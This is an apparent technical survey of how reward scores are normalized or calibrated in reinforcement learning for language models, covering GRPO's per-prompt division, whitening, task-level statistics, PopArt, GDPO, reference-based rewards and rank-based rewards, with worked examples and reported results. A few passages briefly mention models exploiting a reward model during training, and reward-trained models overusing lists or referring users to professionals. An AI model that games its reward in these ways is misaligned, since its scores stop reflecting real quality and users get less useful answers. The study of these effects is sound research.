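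*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains this by treating a score as true quality plus random noise. The variance of a group's scores is then roughly the sum of their variances. In the table below, the standard deviation of the noise is always 0.2, while that of true quality varies.

| True spread | Noise variance without dividing | Noise variance after dividing |
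|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation scales signal and noise by the same factor, so the scores within that prompt stay as informative as before. But it distorts the balance between prompts, because a prompt whose scores are pure noise gets advantages as large as one whose scores reflect real differences in quality.

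In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the gradient. If the noise in the reward has variance τ² and the scores for a prompt have total variance *V*, the expected squared error of the normalized gradient estimate is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2$$

The error floor therefore rises as the variance of the scores falls, but only up to a limit. *V* includes the noise, so the ratio τ²/*V*, the share of the variance that is noise, can't exceed 1.

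If this noise matters in practice, removing low-variance prompts should help more when the trainer divides by each prompt's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues tested such a filter on two games and two kinds of maths problem. It raised the average peak success rate across the four tasks by 2.4 points with GRPO and by 0.8 with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. This fits the prediction, but PPO, which also skips it, gained 6.9 points, so the filter must also help for other reasons.

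Pass-or-fail checks can be noisy too. Hou reversed the checker's verdict at random 10 per cent of the time, and training kept 91 per cent of its usual gain in one run and 106 per cent in another. Hou's explanation is that such errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, and that dividing by the standard deviation restores it exactly. This doesn't quite follow, because the individual rewards are still 0 or 1 and their standard deviation doesn't shrink by the same proportion. When the model solves half the problems, the average gap in advantage is still only 80 per cent of its noise-free value. At a 5 per cent success rate, it is 50 per cent, because false passes increase the standard deviation.

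Raj and colleagues avoided division for a similar reason when they trained their judge, which reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and says which is better. In training, the judge earned 4 points for choosing the right response, minus penalties for scores that differed from the labels. In 78 per cent of groups, all the sampled verdicts chose the same response, so their rewards differed mainly in the penalties. Division would have made a trivial difference in penalties count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong choice.

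They therefore subtracted the mean and did not divide. The resulting judge, which has 26 billion parameters, scored 90.8 per cent on RM-Bench, a test of judges and reward models. A judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3 per cent. They didn't report a version trained with division, so the result shows only that training worked without it.

In another experiment, which used automatically checked tasks, the team still divided by the standard deviation, but used 0.05 whenever the standard deviation was smaller than that. With this floor, a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 and two equally common scores gets advantages of ±0.2 instead of ±1. The right floor depends on the units of the reward, so choosing one requires some of the scale adjustment that division was meant to avoid.

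### When the size of a reward matters

Division can also change which response training favors on a single prompt. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred.

Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time and the model's predictions are all close to 70 per cent. Raising a prediction by one percentage point increases the reward by about 0.014 when the event happens and reduces it by about 0.033 when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each occurs, these changes cancel, so the model stays at 70 per cent. But all the responses in a group face the same outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two changes the same size. Training then pushes the prediction up 70 per cent of the time and down by the same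 amount 30 per cent of the time, so it rises towards 100 per cent.

Bereket and Leskovec found this effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene experiments. With division, the model's stated probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 67 and 68 per cent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the larger error in the probabilities.

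Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a reward scale that developers chose on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to decline to answer more or less often depending on a confidence target, which sets the scale of the reward. With this division, the model declined at nearly the same rate for every target. Removing the division had no consistent effect on how well the model answered.

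### Training with and without division

The most direct evidence about learned reward models comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The paper compares training runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without division, using quality scores alone and combined with two measures of variety. The table gives win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4o.

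| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, dividing | AlpacaEval 2.0, not dividing | Creative writing, dividing | Creative writing, not dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 57.0 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality and varied wording | 57.8 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality and varied meaning | 62.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Dropping the division helped in five of the six comparisons. The sixth difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 to 4 points for creative writing. The responses also became more varied with all three rewards. These results fit the noisy-score explanation, but the experiment didn't measure the noise or check whether the gains came from prompts with little spread.

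Results are more mixed with verifiable rewards. The same paper found little effect on maths problems with pass-or-fail rewards. In Hou's experiments with school maths, the standard method reached 52.6 per cent after 80 steps, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs. Two runs of the same method differed by up to 1.8 points, so Dr. GRPO's advantage could be due to chance.

*RAGEN-2* reports a result in the other direction. Without the variance filter, GRPO and Dr. GRPO had nearly the same peak success rates on both kinds of maths problem and on Sokoban, a box-pushing game. On FrozenLake, where the model crosses a slippery grid and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal, GRPO reached 70.9 per cent and Dr. GRPO 23.2 per cent. Division gives rare successes extra weight, which could matter a lot here, though Dr. GRPO's different treatment of response length may also have contributed.

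## What do reward whitening and normalizing by task do differently?

Whitening rescales every score in a batch with the same mean and standard deviation. This keeps the overall size of the updates steady, but if scores for poems had four times the spread of scores for factual answers, they still do after whitening. Normalizing by task computes separate statistics for each prompt type. This can make the spread similar across types without forcing every prompt to have the same spread, but it needs sensible labels and enough samples of each type.

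### How whitening works

The trainer computes the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of all the scores in a batch and replaces each score with

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

The new scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Some versions then add *m* back to restore the original mean.

Whether whitening keeps or subtracts the mean reward makes little difference if each response has one reward, because a baseline cancels any constant added to every reward. It matters more in PPO implementations that give every token its own reward. Each token's reward is its KL penalty, and the last token's also includes the score. Subtracting a mean of −0.01 from every token's reward adds 1 point to a response of 100 tokens and 5 points to one of 500, which favors longer responses.

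The practice dates back to early work on human feedback in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI shifted and scaled their reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI only shifted the scores, so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Meta whitened the reward scores for Llama 2, partly to balance them against the KL penalty.

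A trainer can also whiten the advantages instead of the rewards, and the choice affects the balance between the reward and the penalty. Dividing rewards by 5 before subtracting the penalty has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying beta by 5. A method in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples one response per prompt, subtracts the penalty from the reward and then whitens the result. This scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the balance stays the same. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, whitening the advantages does change the balance.

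### Differences in level weaken every signal

In the earlier example, one prompt's responses score 9 and 11, and the other's score −1 and 1. The four scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.1.

| Prompt | Score | Whitened | Centered on the prompt's mean, then whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0.78 | −1 |
| First | 11 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Second | −1 | −1.18 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | −0.78 | 1 |

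Whitening the raw scores shrinks the gap between the two responses to each prompt from 2 to 0.39. Nearly all of the standard deviation comes from the difference in scores between the prompts, so when whitening divides by it, the differences that the model could learn from shrink too.

The size of this effect depends on the between-prompt share *S*. Whitening makes the total variance 1, so the average variance within prompts becomes 1 − *S*, and the spread is its square root. In the example, *S* is 0.96 and the spread falls to 0.2. For a more typical share of 0.5, it falls to about 0.71.

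The Adam optimizer can offset a uniform reduction in the gradient. But the KL penalty doesn't shrink along with whitened rewards, so the model stays closer to its starting point on every prompt. Adding a new type of prompt with very low scores weakens the signal for all the old types.

### Centering by prompt and scaling by batch

Hu and colleagues also describe a hybrid that avoids this problem. It first subtracts the mean of each prompt's responses and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch:

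$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r_{\text{prompt}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(r - \bar r_{\text{prompt}}) + \epsilon}$$

Differences in level no longer affect the divisor, so the gaps in the last column of the table remain 2. In a large batch, the divisor hardly depends on any single response, so it acts like a constant, and the hybrid amounts to subtracting the mean with a learning rate that adjusts itself. Unlike dividing by the group's own deviation, the hybrid doesn't inflate trivial differences on one prompt, but it can't correct differences in spread between types of prompts.

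The table shows how batch-wide normalization compared with GRPO in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Only the last row uses the hybrid.

| Test | GRPO | Batch-wide normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult user requests (Chat-Arena-Hard) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2024 maths, after training on MATH | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| AMC 2023 maths, after training on MATH | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500, after training on MATH | 73.0 | 72.0 |
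| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Competition maths with a Python tool | 22.6 | 24.1 |

The first row comes from training on 20,000 general prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model. GRPO sampled four responses per prompt and the whitened method only one, but their final scores were about the same. The KL divergence rose much faster under GRPO, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. A weaker signal under whitening would also produce this difference. In the last row, PPO reached 21.9. The hybrid also used a different estimator for the KL penalty, so its gain may not come from the normalization alone.

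Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the divisor more cleanly in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They subtracted each prompt's mean reward in every run and changed only whether they divided by the prompt's or the batch's standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy in base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on easy or hard maths problems. They attribute this to smaller and steadier updates.

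But a batch-wide divisor can also become too small. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on easy problems, the model soon gave mostly correct answers, and the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch became very small. Dividing by it destabilized training, and subtracting only the mean worked better. On hard problems, the two methods did about equally well.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared normalizing over a minibatch, normalizing within each prompt's group and not normalizing at all, and found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length. Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and logic problems with checked answers, so it doesn't show how a shared divisor affects training on a mix of poems and code.

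### PopArt

Programs that learn to play video games faced unequal reward scales before language models did. A point in *Pong* is worth 1, while eating one ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can earn 1,600. Developers usually clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which trains a program to collect many rewards and ignore their size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposed an alternative called PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

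PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total rewards. The critic, the network that predicts the reward, works in normalized units, and the method converts its output back:

$$V(x) = \sigma\,\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big) + \mu$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the network's representation of the situation, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant of its last layer. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2 and the normalized output is 1.5, so the prediction is 13. If new data move μ to 12 and σ to 4, the same output now gives a prediction of 18. Every prediction has changed, including those that were right. PopArt therefore rescales the last layer whenever the statistics change:

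$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

The normalized output becomes 0.25, and the prediction is again 4 × 0.25 + 12 = 13. GRPO has no critic, so methods built on it don't need this step.

A single mean and standard deviation can't balance several games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives each task its own mean, standard deviation and critic output. To compute the advantage, it subtracts the critic's prediction from the total reward and divides the result by the task's standard deviation. The policy never receives the task's label, so the trained agent works without labels.

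Hessel and colleagues trained one program on 57 Atari games. PopArt raised its median score from 59.7 to 110.7 per cent with clipped rewards, and from 0.3 to 107.0 per cent with the original rewards, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. On the test version of 30 three-dimensional tasks, PopArt raised the mean score from 58.4 to 72.8 per cent.

The result with the original rewards is strong evidence that unequal scales can ruin shared training, but the danger is probably smaller for language models, whose rewards rarely differ a thousandfold. Part of the benefit of normalizing also comes through the critic. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to the critic's lower layers, and Hessel and colleagues' program also uses those layers to choose actions.

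PopArt doesn't solve every problem of scale. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested a standard method on a simple catching game. When Luo multiplied the rewards by 1,000, the method scored 0.002 out of 1 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. When the rewards were very small, it scored close to zero with or without PopArt.

### Task statistics for language models

In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on five kinds of multi-turn task, including web shopping, database queries and operating-system commands. For each task, their task advantage normalization takes the advantages of all that task's tokens in the batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. One model trained this way on all five tasks matched the best results of five separate models. The system also included a new way of sampling attempts, so this comparison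 doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization.

When the advantages come from GRPO, normalizing by task largely compensates for groups with identical scores. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to generate videos, normalizes within each group and then by task. After the first step, a group with mixed scores has a variance of 1 and a group with identical scores has a variance of 0. If only a tenth of a task's groups are mixed and responses have similar lengths, the task's standard deviation is about √0.1, or 0.32. Dividing by it roughly triples the advantages in the mixed groups, so each mixed group gets more weight when a task has few of them.

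Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, subtract each prompt's mean as usual but replace the division within prompts. Their model learns nine kinds of task on long documents, each with its own metric, such as exact matches, ranking quality or word overlap with a reference summary. The divisor for task *k* is

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{u \in U_k} s_u^2}$$

where $U_k$ is the set of the task's prompts in the batch and $s_u$ the standard deviation of the scores for prompt *u*. This leaves out differences in level between prompts. PopArt's σ includes them, so a task whose prompts differ widely in level can still get a weak signal.

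The invented example below has two poem prompts with spreads of 2 and 1, and two factual questions with spreads of 0.5 and 0.1. On each prompt, half the responses score above the mean and half score below it by the same amount. The table gives the advantage of the higher-scoring half.

| Method | Poem A | Poem B | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's mean | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
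| Also divide by the prompt's standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation instead | 1.74 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Divide by the task's σ instead | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0.28 |

Dividing by each task's own σ puts poems and factual questions on the same overall scale, while Question B, whose answers barely differ, still gets a smaller advantage than Question A. But if all the spread on factual questions is noise, the division amplifies that noise across the whole task.

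Lv and colleagues measured how much the average size of the advantage varied across the nine tasks under three methods. They used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across tasks divided by the mean. It was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO (which only subtracts the mean reward), 0.34 for GRPO, and 0.18 for task-level normalization.

GRPO's figure is higher than its equal variance across mixed groups might suggest, because groups with identical scores contribute nothing and the advantages in lopsided groups have a smaller average size. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average size after GRPO's division is 1 when half the answers are correct and 0.44 when 5 per cent are.

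The effect on performance was small. Lv and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 62.2 on six long-document benchmarks with GRPO and 63.0 with their full method. The score on questions about large document collections rose from 65.1 to 69.6, while the score on a retrieval test fell from 67.5 to 65.5. The full method also reweights prompts by difficulty, and they did not test the normalization without the reweighting. They tried four settings for the difficulty estimate, all with task-level normalization, and two of these averaged 61.3 and 61.5, below plain GRPO.

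*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies similar statistics to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on two question-answering datasets to choose which of six larger models to consult about a question. It first divides by the standard deviation within each prompt, then multiplies the advantages by the prompt's spread relative to the batch average, within limits. Finally, it normalizes over each dataset. The multiplication restores some of the differences between prompts that the division removed, and the last step evens out the scale of the advantages across datasets.

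ReCal answered an average of 48.1 per cent of questions correctly across seven test sets. This average fell to 45.6 per cent when Yu and colleagues removed both the multiplication and the dataset normalization. This ablation also doesn't show the effect of the dataset normalization alone.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) tests the mean and the standard deviation separately, but for agents rather than prompt types. It trains a search system in which several agents with different roles each have their own copy of a 7-billion-parameter model.

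| Mean | Standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 28.0 |
| Separate for each agent | Shared | 39.1 |
| Shared | Separate for each agent | 42.9 |
| Separate for each agent | Separate for each agent | 43.8 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement. But the agents don't share one set of weights, so the gains may differ in size for a single model that learns several prompt types.

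Even when advantages have the same scale, a model can learn some tasks faster than others. Zetian Hu, Shunyu Liu and colleagues examined AgentRL's method in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On some tasks the model soon settled on nearly fixed behaviour, while on others it kept trying alternatives for much longer. Late in training, its behaviour on the settled tasks sometimes became erratic again, which the researchers attribute to updates from the unsettled ones. To address this, they adjust each task's limit on how far one batch can move the model.

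### Several rewards for one response

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address a different problem, which arises when one response earns several rewards. Suppose a response can earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. In one group of two, the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, although the better response in the second group wins on both counts. (The figure is 0.71 and not 1 because they divide by *G* − 1 when computing the variance.)

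GDPO normalizes each reward within the prompt, adds up the normalized rewards, and then whitens the sums over the batch. Before whitening, the first group gets ±0.71 and the second gets ±1.41. The table shows results, in per cent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3 | 0 |
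| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The reward for correct tool calls ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. This difference may explain why the model never learned the format without division, though Liu, Dong and colleagues describe the failure as instability.

Another experiment rewarded correct maths answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 23.1 per cent of AIME problems after GRPO and 29.4 per cent after GDPO. The model had solved 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO's advantage was shortening the responses with almost no loss of accuracy.

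GDPO balances the different rewards for a single prompt but not the types of prompt, and it can create an imbalance between types. If safety prompts have four independent rewards and coding prompts have one, the summed advantages have a spread of 2 for safety and 1 for coding. Whitening divides both by the same number, so safety prompts keep twice the weight of coding prompts.

A reward can also stop contributing to training once the model has mastered it. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train a judge and found that the format reward reached its maximum after about 50 steps, while the other rewards kept improving. Fixed weights don't shift the format reward's share of the weight to the harder rewards, so *JudgePanel* adjusts the weights during training.

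### When task statistics mislead

Normalizing by task doesn't correct for differences in scale between prompts with the same task label. Suppose "code" includes some prompts with a spread of 0.05, because the reward is the fraction of unit tests passed, and an equal number with a spread of 0.5, because the reward is pass or fail. The task's σ is 0.36, so typical advantages are 0.14 for the first group and 1.41 for the second, still a tenfold difference. Mislabeling a prompt has a similar effect, because the method then divides its scores by another task's σ.

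One way to avoid labels is to group prompts by difficulty. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) computes the standard deviation only among prompts of comparable difficulty. At the steps the paper reports for a run with eight responses per prompt, 36 to 44 per cent of the mixed groups had exactly one correct or exactly one wrong answer. GRPO's division inflates the advantages of these groups most. But grouping by difficulty may still combine rewards on different scales, such as those of a maths problem with rewards of −1 and 1 and a coding problem with rewards of 0 and 1.

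Rare task types have too few samples for reliable statistics. In *GoLongRL*, summaries make up 0.5 per cent of the data and the batch size is 128. If that means 128 prompts drawn at random, about half the batches contain no summary prompt. Of the rest, about 70 per cent contain only one. The task's σ is then that prompt's own standard deviation, so normalizing by task is the same as dividing within the prompt and has the same risk of amplifying noise.

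A running average over many batches gives steadier statistics, but they lag behind the model. If the model goes from solving half of its maths problems to nearly all of them, the old σ is too large for the new scores. Up-to-date statistics avoid this lag, but they magnify differences in reward more as the spread shrinks. When the spread on each problem falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the factor that multiplies these differences rises from 2 to 10, so a type of problem that the model has almost mastered keeps changing the shared weights.

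Outliers inflate any standard deviation. If 99 advantages in a batch are +1 or −1 and one is 30, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.1, and dividing by it shrinks the other 99 by about two-thirds. With whitening, one extreme score for a poem also weakens the signal for code and refusals. Normalizing by task limits this effect to other creative prompts. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that PopArt limits the normalized size of the outlier itself, because its statistics include the outlier before the update. When each new value has a weight of one in 10,000 in those statistics, no normalized target can exceed 100, which is still a hundred times the typical size.

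## Can scores be calibrated to mean the same on every prompt?

Calibration is meant to make a score of 0.7 mean the same thing for a poem as for a program, whereas normalization just rescales the scores in a batch. To calibrate scores, developers can compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt, replace its score with its rank among the starting model's responses, or train the reward model on an absolute scale. Ranking comes closest to putting every prompt on one scale, but it discards how much better one response is than another. Removing differences in typical scores between prompts can also discard real information about quality, which matters when developers use scores to choose training data.

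### Comparing each response with a reference

Xu and colleagues use a calibrated reward in the multi-task method from *The Perfect Blend*, which they call Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). Every prompt has a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(response score − reference score) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. The subtraction removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score for the prompt. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so one enormous score can't dominate an update. The reference can be a good response from existing training data, or one that the model writes before reinforcement learning begins.

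CGPO needs a fixed range more than most methods do. It gives a reward of 0 to any response that fails a check, such as a program that fails its tests. If the raw scores for a prompt ran from −8 to −3, a failed response would get the highest reward. CGPO also multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, so a constant added to all of a prompt's raw scores would no longer cancel.

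The calibrated reward limits large gaps between scores but leaves small ones small. The table applies it to the lighthouse example with different references.

| Prompt | Scores | Score of the reference | Calibrated rewards | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet question | 7.5, 7.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 8 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Poem, average reference | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.38 |
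| Poem, excellent reference | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 10 | 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.009 |

With average references, the poems still have three times the spread of the answers about the planet, down from four times. With an excellent reference poem, all four poems are almost certain to lose to it, and their spread falls to a fourteenth of the answers' spread. The choice of reference can therefore reverse which prompt has more influence. This could easily happen in a mixed run if professional writers supplied the reference poems and the starting model supplied the reference answers.

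Xu and colleagues say that the calibrated reward makes responses comparable across prompts, relative to whatever produced the references. This qualification is large, because a poem that beats a poor reference 70 per cent of the time may be worse than one that beats an excellent reference 40 per cent of the time. Interpreting the calibrated reward as a probability also requires score gaps to match the log-odds of people's preferences, and long training can inflate those gaps.

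The published results are for CGPO as a whole, so they don't show how much the calibrated reward contributed. When Xu and colleagues removed the correctness checks, coding performance declined despite the calibrated reward.

### Diminishing returns above the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues take the logarithm of the same quantity:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

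The formula follows from how the paper defines the goal. A response is "good" if people would prefer it to the reference, and the trained model should write responses as the starting model would if it wrote only good ones. Each response's probability should then be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times the probability that the response is good. With beta at 1, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{u}$. The two match if *u* is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, which is the formula above.

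This transformation keeps raw score gaps at almost their full size for responses far below the reference and shrinks them almost to nothing for responses far above it. In the earlier example, two responses beat the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, and training on raw scores multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Prompts on which the model already beats the reference therefore lose most of their influence, however widely their raw scores vary, and training concentrates on prompts where the model falls short.

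The reference therefore determines when a prompt stops influencing training. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, so a response counts as good if people would judge it more harmless than a refusal.

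They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using many strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, two separate evaluators preferred the models trained on transformed rewards to those trained on raw rewards. Models trained on raw rewards increasingly wrote lists when the goal was helpfulness, and told users to consult a doctor or other professional when the goal was harmlessness. Models trained on transformed rewards did both much less often.

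Their ablation is a rare direct test of what a difference in level does. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid curve didn't change the results, as expected from the earlier argument about constants. Applying the curve without subtracting a reference made results worse than using raw scores. Without a reference, the reward model's arbitrary level determines where each prompt's scores fall on the curve. If a prompt's scores are all around 8, they fall on the flat part, where even large differences nearly vanish.

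The transformation also makes it easier to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the sum of transformed rewards favors the balanced response. Adding transformed rewards amounts to multiplying these probabilities, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 1.8 times as large as 0.45 × 0.99. The sum has no explicit weights, but the references have a similar effect, since a reward with a lower reference flattens out sooner and then has less influence.

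### Subtracting references without a curve

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, only subtract:

$$r_{\text{con}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are responses that the starting model writes before training. This removes most of the difference in level between prompts and leaves the spread unchanged. In theory, it can reduce noise in PPO but can't change the best policy.

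Yet Shen, Zhang and colleagues report sizeable gains over ordinary PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 and human annotators judged the responses. With five references per prompt, the method led PPO (wins minus losses) by 18.5 percentage points on requests for help and 17.7 on tests of harmlessness. With one reference, the leads were 2.9 and 15.7 points. Each test had only about 100 prompts, so the margin of error is around 15 points. Reward also tended to improve more on prompts where the starting model had scored badly.

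Another change to the reward may explain part of the gain. The subtraction makes rewards smaller, so the trainer multiplies them by the running mean of the raw rewards divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards. If the raw mean is 4 and the contrastive mean is 0.5, every difference between scores becomes eight times as large, which effectively weakens the KL penalty. The contrastive mean is close to zero at the start of training, because the model and the references come from the same source, so the factor can be very large or even negative. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtracted a reference without this factor and saw no gain.

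Shen, Zhang and colleagues also argue that their reward reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model makes many errors. In their analysis, which uses rewards of 0 and 1, the reward model wrongly passes a fraction $c_0$ of bad responses and wrongly fails a fraction $c_1$ of good ones. The average gap between good and bad responses is then multiplied by $1 - c_0 - c_1$. This is correct, but the gap in the raw reward shrinks by the same factor, so the subtraction does not further reduce the influence of these prompts.

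### Replacing scores with ranks

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace a response's score with its rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

A response that scores higher than 90 per cent of the starting model's responses to the same prompt gets 0.9. If ties are negligible, a tenth of the starting model's responses fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Every prompt therefore starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Changing a prompt's original scores in a way that preserves their order, such as adding a constant or stretching them, doesn't affect the calibrated scores.

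This also equalizes how far the KL penalty lets the model move. The term *Z*(*x*) in the formula for the best policy is usually different for every prompt, but with ranks it is always

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

With beta at 0.1, the average response after ideal training ranks at the starting model's 90th percentile, and the divergence from that model is 1.3 nats. Both figures are the same for poems and for answers about the planet. In the earlier example with raw scores, the divergence was sixteen times as large for the poems as for the answers about the planet.

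Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the known value of *Z* to avoid policy-gradient training altogether. Their method, QRPO, trains the language model by regression, minimizing

$$\Big(C(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the response the same probability as the best policy would. With raw scores, a trainer would have to estimate *Z* for each prompt from samples, and rare high scores would dominate that estimate. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples if scores follow a standard normal curve and beta is 0.1.

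Training with QRPO on LeetCode programming problems raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average pass rate from 20.9 to 32.7 per cent. Each program was scored by the fraction of tests it passed. Direct preference optimization reached 30.2 per cent, and REBEL, which fits differences in reward between two responses, reached 26.1 per cent. QRPO also did consistently well on chat. These comparisons are between whole training methods, so they don't show how much the ranks contributed.

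Balashankar and colleagues compared raw scores with ranks under PPO, using a PaLM 2 model. At a given distance from the starting model, ranks gave higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness. On summaries, ranks matched the best alternative methods. They also performed about as well as GRPO. Each run trained on only one kind of task, so the experiments didn't test whether ranks balance a mixture of tasks.

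Ranks have the same distribution on every prompt, so a developer can apply one curve across all prompts. For models that will write several responses and keep the best, Balashankar and colleagues used $e^{10C}$ because it rewards the top ranks most. For harmlessness, they used a curve that mainly penalizes the lowest ranks, since an attacker can ask repeatedly and keep the worst response. These curves improved win rates in the corresponding tests by 3 to 8 per cent over other methods.

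### What ranks cost

Ranks need many samples. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses from the starting model for each prompt. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every rank for a prompt is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

where *K* is the number of samples. For 100 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 740 samples. On the SK Telecom run's 100,000 prompts, 100 samples each would mean 10 million extra responses, about six times as many as the run itself generated. Developers can generate them once in advance and reuse them, and Matrenok and colleagues found that more samples improved results.

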